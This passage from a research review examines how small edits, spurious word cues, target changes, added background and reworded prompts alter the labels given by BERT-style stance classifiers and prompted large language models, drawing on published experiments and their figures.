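To test this, Niven and Kao removed the claim and the reason and trained BERT on the warrants alone. This leaves no argument for a warrant to complete, yet BERT's best run still scored 71%. With only the reason restored, the best run scored 75%, and with only the claim restored, 73%. They add these gains of four and two points to the 71% and conclude that cues account for all of the 77%. The addition is rather loose, since the scores come from the best runs of separately trained models, whose gains may not add up. But the median scores, which don't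 depend on this addition, are also close, at 71% with the whole item and 68% with the warrants alone.

Their last experiment is more convincing. They made a second copy of each item, in which they negated the claim and swapped the correct warrant for the wrong one. For the claim "Google is a harmful monopoly", the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is now correct once and wrong once, so its wording alone can't show whether it is correct. A program that ignored the claim would pick the same warrant both times and score exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on the mirrored data and scored 53% in its best run.

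The result doesn't transfer directly to stance classifiers, because the training set was very small and choosing a warrant is a different task. Niven and Kao also found that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did, since it had learned when to ignore the word and use other cues. So we shouldn't expect one inserted "not" to make a classifier label every text as opposing, and the tautology barely affected the single-dataset classifier for the 2016 tweets.

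Schiller and colleagues' data could test the explanation more directly. If "not" signals opposition, most of the labels the tautology changed should have changed to "against". They report only overall scores, so the direction of the changes is unknown.

#### Finding cues with mutual information

Researchers can search a stance dataset for possible cues with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

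PMI(word, label) = log [ P(word and label) / (P(word) × P(label)) ]

If 200 of 1,000 tweets have the label "refute" and 50 contain the word "blocks", we would expect 50 × 0.2 = 10 tweets to have both by chance. If 40 have both, that is 4 times the expected number, so the PMI is log₂ 4 = 2. A PMI of zero means that knowing a tweet contains the word doesn't help predict whether it has the label.

Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021), in *tWT–WT*, calculated PMI for WT-WT, a dataset of about 51,000 labelled tweets on company mergers. Each target is a merger, such as the one between the health insurers Aetna and Humana. A tweet can support or refute the idea that the merger will go ahead, comment on it, or be unrelated. These are the five words with the highest PMI for each label in the tweets on healthcare mergers, starting with the most common. The figure in brackets is the share of tweets with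 that label that contain the word.

| Label | Words |
|---|---|
| Support | billion (26.2%), close (6.4%), approve (5.1%), approves (3.3%), shareholder (0.7%) |
| Refute | block (21.8%), blocked (5.5%), blocks (4.8%), sues (4.3%), urges (3.0%) |
| Comment | merger (29.3%), healthcare (11.8%), ceo (3.7%), trial (3.4%), mean (2.3%) |
| Unrelated | bid (19.0%), agreement (16.7%), merge (11.3%), stocks (3.4%), size (2.6%) |

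Kaushal and colleagues are only partly right to treat these words as spurious cues. "Billion" is one, since the price of a merger doesn't determine whether it will happen. But a tweet reporting that a judge "blocks" a merger is excellent evidence that the merger will fail, and a careful reader would use it too. The word becomes misleading when the judge has blocked one merger and the stance target is another. PMI measures only association, so a person still has to decide whether the association is spurious.

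We also can't learn about "not" from the lists, because Kaushal and colleagues removed stop words (very common words) before the calculation, and these usually include "not".

PMI can also rank rare words too highly. "Shareholder" is in the table although fewer than 1% of the supporting tweets contain it, so it could help a classifier very little. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses a variant, local mutual information, that also weights each word by how often it occurs with the label. Because this weighting can favour very common words, the paper takes the logarithm of the frequency. It looks for cues in language inference, the task from which the tautology edit comes. Earlier studies of that task found that "no" and "nobody" strongly predict the label "contradiction".

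#### Do stance classifiers use the cues?

A cue in the data does harm only if the classifier uses it. In *SSR*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on the 2016 competition tweets, then removed every test tweet that contained any of the 200 features with the highest PMI for each label. On the competition's scale of 0 to 100, BERT scored 69.2 on the full test set and 51.7 on the remaining 403 tweets. The drop suggests that BERT depends heavily on such words. But many of these words, like "blocks", are presumably legitimate evidence, and tweets without them may be harder for people to classify too.

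In *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (2020), Allaway and McKeown studied sentiment words, which are positive or negative in tone, as cues to stance in online debate comments. Of the comments in favour of their topic, 80% had more positive than negative words, but only 41% of the opposing comments had more negative than positive words. They then replaced sentiment words with synonyms of the opposite tone until the balance of positive and negative words in the comment reversed, and compared BERT's F1 before and after.

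| Comments | Change in tone | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | Positive to negative | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| For | Negative to positive | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Against | Negative to positive | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Against | Positive to negative | 0.76 | 0.80 |

All four changes are in the direction expected of a classifier that associates positive words with support and negative words with opposition. They are small, given that the edits reversed the overall tone of each comment. Some of the replacements were poor (in one comment, "terrible" became "tremendous"), so part of the change may come from comments whose meaning changed. The experiment is good evidence that a stance classifier uses sentiment as a cue, and equally good evidence that it also uses a lot of other information.

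### Classifiers that ignore the target

In the mirrored argument data, BERT did no better than a program that didn't use the claim. A stance classifier can likewise fail to use its target. To measure how much the target contributes, Kaushal and colleagues trained pairs of BERT classifiers on several sets of tweets. One classifier in each pair received the tweet and the target, while the other, the "target-blind" classifier, received only the tweet.

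On WT-WT, both classifiers were trained on three healthcare mergers and tested on the fourth, with each merger held out in turn. Both had an average macro F1 of 0.720. The dataset's creators had put human performance at 0.736, so the target-blind classifier scored 0.016 lower than people who could see the target. On two of the four mergers, it scored slightly higher than those people.

The other datasets gave similar results. The table shows macro F1:

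| Dataset | Target-blind | With target | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WT-WT, healthcare mergers | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.230 |
| WT-WT, entertainment merger | 0.347 | 0.433 | 0.201 |
| 2016 competition | 0.675 | 0.695 | 0.313 |
| Rumours, 2017 | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.189 |
| Rumours, 2019 | 0.577 | 0.604 | 0.171 |
| Encryption debate | 0.778 | 0.755 | 0.424 |

The target-blind classifier had an accuracy of 0.708 on the 2016 tweets, compared with 0.738 for the one that received the target. Always answering with the most common label would have scored 0.572.

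The likely reason is that the text usually reveals the target. A tweet about Anthem and Cigna has the Anthem–Cigna merger as its target, and a tweet about Hillary Clinton's emails has Clinton. Only 2% of the tweets in WT-WT have labels for more than one target, and none of the tweets from 2016 do. When each tweet has one target and one label, a classifier can learn to predict the label from the tweet's words without using the target.

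These scores show that the datasets hardly require the target. A classifier that receives the target might still use it, but gain little because the text already provides the same information. In the entertainment row, where the classifier had trained only on healthcare mergers, including the target raised the score by 0.086. To see whether a classifier uses the target, we have to change the target and keep the text the same.

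#### Changing the target

Kaushal and colleagues rebuilt WT-WT so that most tweets appear with several targets. Their example is a tweet about discord between Anthem and Cigna that makes the merger look doubtful:

| Target | Correct label |
|---|---|
| Anthem–Cigna merger (original) | Refute |
| Anthem–Cigna merger, negated | Support |
| CVS–Aetna merger | Unrelated |
| CVS–Aetna merger, negated | Unrelated |

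The expanded dataset repeats every tweet that supports or refutes a merger, with the target negated and the label reversed. It also pairs every tweet about a single merger with a different merger, labeled "unrelated". To keep negated targets from becoming a cue for support or opposition, it includes them for 50% of the "comment" pairs and 75% of the "unrelated" pairs, with the labels unchanged. These additions more than doubled the original dataset, to 111,596 pairs.

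After training on the new data, the classifier that was not given the target averaged 0.264 on the healthcare mergers, barely above the 0.222 from random guessing. The classifier that was given the target averaged 0.510.

The first of these figures was bound to be low, because a target-blind classifier has to give all four pairs in the table the same label and so can get at most two of them right. The 0.510 is more informative, because this classifier had the target and was trained on data in which it couldn't do well without it, yet it still scored much lower than the 0.720 on the original dataset. Some of the drop may come from the negated targets, which no researcher would use in practice. Even so, much of the original 0.720 must have come from associations between words and labels that no longer held once a tweet could have several targets.

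Yuan and colleagues changed the targets without retraining the classifier. One of their examples is a sarcastic tweet about Clinton's claim to be transparent, which mentions "the 30k deleted emails". BERT correctly labelled it "against" for the target "Hillary Clinton". It gave the same label when they changed the target to "Feminist Movement" or "Atheism", although the tweet has nothing to do with either.

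They did the same systematically with two new versions of the 2016 test set. In one, they replaced each target with another that the tweet didn't mention, so the correct label became "none". In the other, they negated the target and reversed the label.

| Test set | BERT, target-blind | BERT, with target |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| Replaced targets | 32.0 | 47.1 |
| Negated targets | 17.6 | 17.4 |

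The scores for replaced targets are hard to compare with the others. The competition's score would be zero on a set where every correct label is "none", so this row presumably uses another measure. Within the row, the classifier with the target does clearly better, so BERT makes some use of the target, and the tweet about the emails is an extreme case.

With negated targets there is no such difference. A classifier that keeps its label when the target changes from "Climate Change is a Real Concern" to its opposite will be wrong wherever it was right before, which explains the very low scores. BERT with the target did no better than BERT without it, so adding "not" to the target had practically no effect on its answers. The test is somewhat unfair for people and movements, because it isn't obvious what a stance towards a negated target like "NOT Hillary Clinton" would be.

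If the habit comes from training data with one target per text, adding a second target should weaken it. Liu, Yap and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Guiding Computational Stance Detection with Expanded Stance Triangle Framework*. They begin with a post whose author believes in science and wears a mask to protect others. A classifier correctly labelled the post as in favour of wearing a mask, but also labelled it as in favour of "no mask activity" and "CD Disk".

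Liu and colleagues then had annotators label tweets from the 2016 training data for a second target, on which the author's stance was different. For example, the tweet "So can unborn children have rights now?" is against abortion but in favour of unborn children. They added 1,500 such pairs to the training data. They measured how much the classifier's predicted probabilities changed when the target was removed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was larger after the new training, so the predictions depended more on the target. This supports the idea that single-target training data is a cause.

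More varied data doesn't completely solve the problem, though. Allaway and McKeown used debate comments with a median of four topics each, and designed their classifier to make better use of the topic. It was right on 73% of comment-topic pairs where the comment had no conflicting labels, but only 55% where the same comment was for one topic and against another.

Ignoring the target explains why a classifier keeps a label that should change, but not why a typo changes a label that should stay the same. Typos in the target wouldn't affect a classifier that ignored it completely. Ignoring the target may still contribute indirectly, because a classifier that relies only on the text could be more sensitive to damage to one word. None of these experiments tested that.

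### Does more training data make classifiers more fragile?

The jointly trained model in *Stance Detection Benchmark* learned from far more texts than the single-dataset classifiers, and its performance fell more under every edit. Schiller and colleagues suspected that the additional data was the cause. Every dataset has biases from its annotators, and a model trained on more data has more opportunity to learn them. Edits that disturb patterns learned from those biases should then lower its performance more.

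They tested this by retraining both kinds of classifier on 10%, 30% and 70% of the training data, with the test sets unchanged. The joint model's relative resilience was 3.9 points lower than that of the single-dataset classifiers with all the data, but only 1.5 points lower with 10% of it. They conclude that more training data directly reduces robustness, probably through overfitting to biases.

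One objection to this is that relative resilience is based on the absolute loss in score, and a classifier trained on little data is less accurate, so its score has less room to fall. If a classifier were no better than guessing, no edit could make it much worse, and its relative resilience would be close to 100%.

The preprint of *Stance Detection Benchmark* contains the figures needed to check this. Random guessing would score 0.363 on average over the ten datasets. Subtracting that from the score on unedited texts gives a classifier's lead over guessing, and one minus its relative resilience gives its average loss. (The preprint puts the gap with all the data at 3.8 points, because it uses a different correctness ratio for the paraphrase.) For the joint model with 10% of the data, the calculation is

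0.030 / (0.586 − 0.363) = 0.13

so the edits removed 13% of its lead. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Training data used | Joint: unedited score | Joint: loss | Joint: share of lead lost | Single: unedited score | Single: loss | Single: share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.586 | 0.030 | 13% | 0.490 | 0.015 | 12% |
| 30% | 0.632 | 0.052 | 19% | 0.556 | 0.023 | 12% |
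| 70% | 0.662 | 0.066 | 22% | 0.603 | 0.030 | 13% |
| 100% | 0.670 | 0.071 | 23% | 0.618 | 0.033 | 13% |

The objection is right for the single-dataset classifiers. As the training data grew, the performance they lost to edits more than doubled, but so did their lead over guessing, and the share of that lead they lost hardly changed. These results show no sign that more data made the classifiers more fragile.

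The joint model, by contrast, lost 13% of its lead with a tenth of the training data and 23% with all of it. A larger lead can't explain the increase in the percentage lost, so something about training on a large mixture of datasets made the model more sensitive to the edits.

The experiment also helps show whether the joint model's fragility came from its earlier training on general language tasks, which the main results left open. The model had this training in every row of the table, yet with 10% of the stance data it was almost as robust as the single-dataset classifiers. The earlier training therefore can't cause the fragility on its own, although it could still make the model more susceptible to whatever it learns from the stance data.

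It's less clear that the cause is bias in the data. If the number of passes stayed the same, training on a tenth of the data also meant a tenth as many weight updates. The model would then have stayed closer to its starting point, which could make it more robust whatever the data contained. Training on the small sample for ten times as many passes would separate the two explanations. Schiller and colleagues did not run this test or identify particular words that the joint model had come to rely on.

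The way the gap narrowed does favour Schiller and colleagues' account. It narrowed mostly because the tautology did less damage to the joint model, and partly because the paraphrase also did less. Both edits change which words the classifier sees, so they could disturb a learned association between words and labels. Typing errors contributed little to the narrowing. This fits the account, because Schiller and colleagues attribute the damage from typing errors to WordPiece splitting misspelt words, and think it unlikely that a classifier learns misspellings as a sign of either stance.

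## Do large language models have the same weakness?

Large language models also change their labels after edits that preserve the author's position, but researchers have tested some parts of the input much better than others. A prompted model receives the post, the researcher's instructions, and sometimes extra context. Experiments on stance show that added context can cause a model to choose the wrong label. Rewording the instructions changes many labels in other classification tasks, and older evidence suggests the same for stance. The best evidence on edits to the post itself comes from tests that don't involve stance.

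### Edits to the post

No published study appears to have applied the three edits of *Stance Detection Benchmark* (typing errors, a paraphrase and the tautology) to a prompted model and counted the stance labels that changed. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection*, altering 10%, 30% and 50% of the items in three stance datasets. In some items they swapped words such as "oppose" and "support" but kept the old label, and in others they changed the label but kept the text. On the 2016 competition tweets, the score of BERTweet, a BERT-style classifier, fell from 70.8 with 10% of the items altered to 46.6 with 50%. The score of DeepSeek-R1, a large language model from 2025 that was given a chain of prompts, fell only from 75.5 to 74.1.

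The paper credits the model's logical reasoning, but a simpler explanation is that DeepSeek-R1 was prompted, so it never learned from the altered items. Those were presumably training items, because even a perfect classifier would have scored only about 50 if half of the test labels had been wrong. The result therefore doesn't show how DeepSeek-R1 would label an edited post.

For recent commercial models, we have to rely on general tests. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) edited the prompts of six multiple-choice tests on subjects such as science, mathematics and logic. It tested two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six open-weight models, which anyone can download.

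The word-level edits include typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, and deleted stop words. Padding adds characters such as quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. Added phrases include personas and emotional appeals. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful edit of each type, averaged over the six tests. The number after an open-weight model's name is its size in billions of weights.

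| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added phrases | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

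These figures overstate the loss from a typical edit, because each comes from the worst edit in its group. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.8 points across typos, deleted stop words and extra spaces. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the loss to 2.4 points. GPT-5 was run at its minimal reasoning setting and might have lost less with more reasoning.

Edits that damaged the questions explain little of the loss. A language model judged samples of every edit, and three experts checked samples of the edits most likely to cause trouble. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the edited question kept all the information needed to answer it. Paraphrasing did little harm to most models' performance, although Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

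As with the trained classifiers, changes in accuracy don't show how many answers changed. *Brittlebench* offers a partial measure, the brittleness score. If a model answers a share *p* of a question's versions correctly, the variance for that question is p(1 − p), which is zero when the model is always right or always wrong. Brittleness is this variance averaged over all questions, divided by the total variance in correctness. It was over 25% for the commercial models and around half for most of the open-weight ones.

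The brittleness score is easier to interpret as the chance that two randomly chosen versions of a question differ in correctness. For a model that is right 90% of the time with a brittleness of 25%, the total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the part within questions is a quarter of that, or 0.0225. The chance is twice the within-question variance, or 4.5%. For a model that is right 70% of the time with a brittleness of 50%, it is 21%. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs, since Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once.

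These rates can't be applied to stance. In a multiple-choice question, the answer options and the model's knowledge of the subject may make up for a damaged word, but in a tweet that word may be the only evidence of the author's position, as with the hashtag "#ecocide". Other tweets express a position in several ways, so it would still be clear without one of the words. *Brittlebench* does show, however, that commercial models of this generation aren't immune to small edits.

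### Context added to the post

Posts often assume knowledge that a reader may lack, so researchers sometimes add background about the target to the prompt. The background can help with interpretation, but it doesn't change the post, so the correct label stays the same. In *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, Nguyen and Kim (2025) tested how the added background affected the predicted labels.

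Eight models from 2024 labelled three sets of tweets with 12 targets in all, first with no background and then with a Wikipedia excerpt about the target. The models were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, four sizes of Qwen2.5, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Accuracy was lower with the excerpt in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, by 4.4 points on average.

Nguyen and Kim also had GPT-4o mini rewrite the excerpts to be for or against the target. Excerpts rewritten to oppose the target caused the largest drop in the study, lowering the macro F1 of Llama 3.2 3B on the 2016 tweets by 27.9 points. The original excerpts lowered macro F1 by at most 15.7 points for any model.

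On one dataset, P-Stance, macro F1 rose for half of the models even though their accuracy fell, probably because of how macro F1 is calculated. P-Stance has only the labels "for" and "against", but a prompted model can still answer "neutral". If it does so even once, the calculation may include "neutral" as a third label with an F1 of zero, which cuts the average by a third. Qwen2.5 14B, for example, had an accuracy of 81.7% without background but a macro F1 of only 54.2, almost exactly two thirds of that. Background that stopped the model from answering "neutral" would raise macro F1 sharply without making more labels correct.

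To explain the losses, Nguyen and Kim had four of the models label the stance of each excerpt, and then calculated how far the labels of the tweets moved towards it:

net adoption rate = share of tweets given the excerpt's label when the model sees the excerpt − the same share when it does not

If a model labels an excerpt "against", and labels 30% of the tweets "against" without the excerpt and 38% with it, the net adoption rate is 8 points. The average rate was positive in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Among the labels that changed to match the excerpt, more became wrong than became right.

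A positive rate doesn't prove that the excerpt's stance caused the change, since any added text might make a model choose "against" more often. The rewritten excerpts are better evidence. On P-Stance, Claude 3 Haiku lost 18.0 points of accuracy with excerpts against the target but only 2.4 with excerpts in favour, so the direction of the bias mattered. Llama 3.2 3B lost about 20 points with either, which suggests that most of its loss came from the added text, regardless of stance.

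When Nguyen and Kim's prompts told the models to ignore the excerpt's stance and reason step by step, performance still fell in most cases. A BERT classifier trained with Wikipedia excerpts was more robust in this respect. Adding the plain excerpts never changed its accuracy by more than 1.2 points.

Some background does help. *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (Beck, Yazdani and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models: GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B and Ministral 3 14B. A short description of the target, written by GPT-4o mini, raised their macro F1 by an average of 5.1 points on a subset of the 2016 tweets. The results varied so little between models that all four must have gained. One of them, Qwen2.5 32B, had lost 1.8 points when given Wikipedia excerpts in Nguyen and Kim's test on tweets from the same competition. The content of the background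 therefore seems to matter more than its presence.

Even helpful context changed some correct labels to wrong ones. The table shows how each kind of context changed GPT-OSS 20B's labels on the 2016 tweets and on WT-WT, the dataset about company mergers.

| Added context | 2016 tweets: wrong to right | 2016 tweets: right to wrong | Mergers: wrong to right | Mergers: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
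| Description of the target | 13% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Author's username | 12% | 8% | 7% | 8% |
| Author's biography | 14% | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| Author's other tweets | 16% | 12% | 8% | 11% |
| Generated notes on the tweet | 17% | 14% | 7% | 14% |

On the merger tweets, with the description of the target, 738 wrong labels became correct and 746 correct ones became wrong. Macro F1 fell by only 0.6 points, although about 16% of the labels changed between right and wrong. Some of these labels would have changed even without the description, because the model's settings made its answers partly random.

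When Beck and colleagues added other tweets by the same author to the input, on a dataset about COVID-19 policies, more than 90% of the newly wrong labels were "favor" or "against". In Dogan and colleagues' experiment with trained classifiers, by contrast, edits to the tweet shifted some labels towards neutral. A count of opinion could therefore include too many or too few people with a clear view, depending on what has changed in the input.

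### Rewording the instructions

A prompted model generates its label as text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, explain why this makes labels sensitive to the wording of the prompt. If a model gives "against" a probability of 0.48 and "neutral" 0.46, a rewording that moves 0.02 from "against" to "neutral" changes the most likely label. If the probabilities were 0.90 and 0.05, the same shift would not change it. Rewording should therefore mostly affect posts for which more than one label is plausible.

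Labels can also change between two runs of the same prompt, because many systems sample tokens at random according to their probabilities. Setting the temperature parameter to zero makes the system select the most likely token every time. Barrie and colleagues note that small differences in how the hardware does the calculation can still change a close result.

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, set the temperature to zero and varied only the wording. Liu wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning for each of two tasks and ran them on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024. The measure was inter-prompt reliability, which treats prompts like human annotators and checks how often they agree. For any two prompts,

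pairwise agreement rate = number of items given the same label under both prompts / number of items

Here is an invented example with five posts and three prompts:

| Post | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For | For | For |
| 2 | Against | Against | Against |
| 3 | Neutral | Against | Neutral |
| 4 | For | For | Neutral |
| 5 | Against | Against | Against |

Prompts A and B agree on four of the five posts, so their agreement rate is 0.8. The rate is also 0.8 for A and C, and 0.6 for B and C, so the average is 0.73. If the prompts mean the same thing, the flip rate between them is one minus the agreement rate. Unlike Cohen's kappa, the agreement rate doesn't correct for chance. Two prompts that each label 90% of posts "against" must agree on at least 80% of them, even if the exceptions are completely different posts.

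In Liu's first task, the models sorted 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39% to 76%. On average, GPT-4o mini gave different labels to about 29% of the questions when given two prompts with the same meaning (an agreement rate of about 0.71).

In the second task, the models rated the truth of 1,200 political claims on a six-level scale. Liu concludes that they were much more stable here because they could rely on factual knowledge. This conclusion depends heavily on the measure, which gave partial credit for close ratings, so two ratings one level apart counted as 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 of an agreement. When Liu required identical ratings, agreement between prompts was 0.46 to 0.71. These rates varied less from pair to pair than in the first task, but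 even the pair of prompts that agreed most produced different ratings for 29% of the claims.

Running several prompts and taking the most common label gave steadier results. With groups of ten prompts, agreement for GPT-4o mini on the question task rose to about 0.95. Some of the rise may come from overlap between the groups, because two random groups of ten drawn from the same twenty prompts would share five on average. Taking the most common label also can't correct a mistake the model makes under most wordings.

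Neither of Liu's tasks was stance classification, and both models are fairly small and old. However, *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) reports similar problems in ten frontier models from seven providers on tasks with ordered labels. Reordering the labels, or reordering or moving the worked examples, changed between 8.5% and 61.5% of the predictions.

The evidence on stance is older. *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024) describes tests of ChatGPT, PaLM 2 and Falcon 7B on four tasks, including classifying stance towards rumours. On the stance task, Falcon 7B's compliance with the prompt varied by up to 55% across prompts. Across the four tasks, asking for a numerical score instead of a label made most models less accurate. The paper warns that different prompts can produce different proportions of each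 label, which could change a study's conclusions.

### Rewriting policy statements

Free rewording changes several features of a sentence at once, so it can't show which one changed the answer. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) made controlled changes to the grammar of 239 policy statements from voting advice applications, which help voters find parties that share their views. They asked four open-weight models to rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7.

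This task differs from stance classification because the models gave their own agreement with a statement, and that has no correct answer.

The table illustrates the six rewrites with an invented statement, "The council should tax car journeys".

| Rewrite | Example | Intended effect on meaning | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The council should not tax car journeys | Reversed | 239 |
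| Opposite | The council should exempt car journeys from tax | Reversed | 239 |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | Car journeys should be taxed by the council | Preserved | 194 |
| It-cleft | It is car journeys that the council should tax | Preserved | 236 |
| Wh-cleft | What the council should tax is car journeys | Preserved | 238 |
| Support verb | The council should impose a tax on car journeys | Preserved | 122 |

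A language model wrote the four meaning-preserving versions, and Huang and colleagues checked them all by hand. That check was important because language models can get such edits wrong. In *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 often failed to change the voice of a sentence when asked, or also added synonyms or deleted content. An automatic filter was a poor substitute for human checking, since only 43% of the voice changes it accepted were valid.

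Each model rated every version 30 times. Huang and colleagues averaged the ratings and counted a leaning as clear only if the confidence interval lay entirely on one side of a narrow neutral zone. They recorded a flip when a model's leanings on the two versions were clear but inconsistent. If the rewrite preserved the meaning, a flip meant agreeing with one version and disagreeing with the other. If the rewrite reversed the meaning, a flip meant agreeing with both or disagreeing with both.

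The highest flip rate for any single rewrite was 27.0% in Gemma 3 4B, 19.0% in Gemma 3 12B, 23.0% in Qwen3 4B and 14.3% in Qwen3 14B. Rewrites that reversed the meaning produced more flips than rewrites that preserved it, so the most common failure was to output the same stance on a policy and its opposite. Similarly, BERT tended to keep its label when Yuan and colleagues negated the target.

Rewrites that preserved the meaning still changed the ratings. The next table shows the typical difference between the average ratings of the original and the rewrite, in points on the seven-point scale. This is the root mean square difference, so large shifts count more. Very little of it is due to chance, because each average comes from 30 ratings.

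| Rewrite | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| It-cleft | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Wh-cleft | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Support verb | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Part of the effect of the clefts may be reasonable, because they can change a statement's meaning. "It is car journeys that the council should tax" suggests that the council should tax car journeys and nothing else. Somebody who wants to tax both car journeys and parking could agree with the plain statement but hesitate over this one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that small changes of meaning may remain. This explanation is much weaker for passives, which shifted Gemma 3 4B's ratings by almost as much.

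#### Activation patching

Huang and colleagues also looked for the place inside the models where the rating changes. A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token, called activations, updates it and passes it to the next layer. Activation patching replaces some of these numbers to see how they affect the output:

1. Run the model on the original statement and save its activations.
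2. Run it on the rewritten statement, but replace the activations at one layer with the saved ones.
3. Check how far the rating returns to the one for the original statement.

The researchers repeated this for each layer, replacing only the activations of the prompt's last token, from which the model produces its rating. They tested each layer's whole output and, separately, the outputs of its attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and its multilayer perceptron, which processes the information held at each token.

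They measured the result with a restoration score:

restoration = 1 − (distance from the original after patching / distance from the original before patching)

The distance depends on how far the probabilities move along the scale. Suppose a model always rates the original 6 and the rewrite 3, so the distance is 3. If patching changes the rewrite's rating to 5, the remaining distance is 1 and the restoration score is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67.

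Replacing the whole output of a middle or late layer restored the original ratings best, while replacing either component's output alone did much less. The pattern was similar for rewrites that preserved the meaning and those that reversed it, which suggests that both kinds of change reach the model's final answer in a similar way.

Restoring the original rating by replacing the last token's activations in the late layers doesn't identify the cause of the change. Those activations contain most of the information that determines the rating, so replacing them should restore the original rating wherever the change began. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they found where an intervention is sufficient to restore the answer, not where the sensitivity originates.

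#### What carries over to stance classification

The flip rates themselves don't apply to stance labels. A post usually contains evidence of its author's position, which should make its label more stable than a rating with no correct answer. Models' own political stances also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a study based on politicians' social media posts, found that a model's multiple-choice stance matched its direct response in only 59.8% of the retained cases.

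The difficulty with negation is more likely to carry over to stance classification, because a stance classifier also has to work out what a "not" applies to, and trained classifiers have trouble with this too. The effects of passives and clefts might also carry over, since both tasks require the model to interpret the sentence before answering. To find out, researchers would need to apply the same rewrites to posts whose authors' stances are known.

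### Are larger models more robust?

Larger models usually changed less, but the advantage depends on the type of edit and on how researchers count the changes. Huang and colleagues compared two sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3, and also tested statements with two rewrites at once:

| Measure | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, two meaning-preserving rewrites | 13–16% | 0–2% | 7–17% | 0–3% |
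| Flips, one meaning-preserving and one meaning-reversing rewrite | 28–37% | 10–33% | 22–48% | 8–29% |
| Ratings with a clear leaning | nearly all | just over half | 54–68% | 40–56% |

The flip rate is calculated only from pairs in which both ratings have a clear leaning. By this measure, the larger models look almost perfectly stable after two meaning-preserving rewrites. But it misses changes from clear agreement to neutral, which a stance study would count as errors. The larger models gave fewer clear ratings, so more of their changes may have gone uncounted.

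The larger models' average ratings also shifted by fewer points, but their ratings varied less between statements. Dividing the variance caused by rewording by the variance between statements gives a fairer comparison. For passives, this ratio falls from 0.28 in Gemma 3 4B to 0.14 in the 12B model, and from 0.24 in the smaller Qwen3 model to 0.15 in the larger one. For it-clefts, it falls only from 0.47 to 0.37 in Qwen3 and is 0.33 in both Gemma models. Some of the larger models' apparent stability therefore comes from ratings that stay closer to the middle of the scale.

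Larger models also tended to lose less accuracy in Nguyen and Kim's experiment, which did involve stance. Averaged over the three datasets, the Wikipedia excerpts lowered accuracy by 9.1 points in Llama 3.2 3B and 3.7 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen2.5, the loss was 6.1 points at 3B, 1.7 at 7B, 2.4 at 14B and 1.6 at 32B, so most of the improvement came between 3B and 7B.

Larger models had less of an advantage on misspelt and badly spaced text. In *Brittlebench*, the worst word-level edit lowered accuracy by 9.3 points for Qwen3 4B and 7.5 for Qwen3 32B, and by 9.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 7.1 for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5 was highly accurate on the unedited questions, but its accuracy fell as much as Qwen3 4B's. Researchers who choose a model for its size or general ability therefore still need to test it on the kind of messy text they plan to label.

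## Do the errors fall evenly across targets, tones and speakers?

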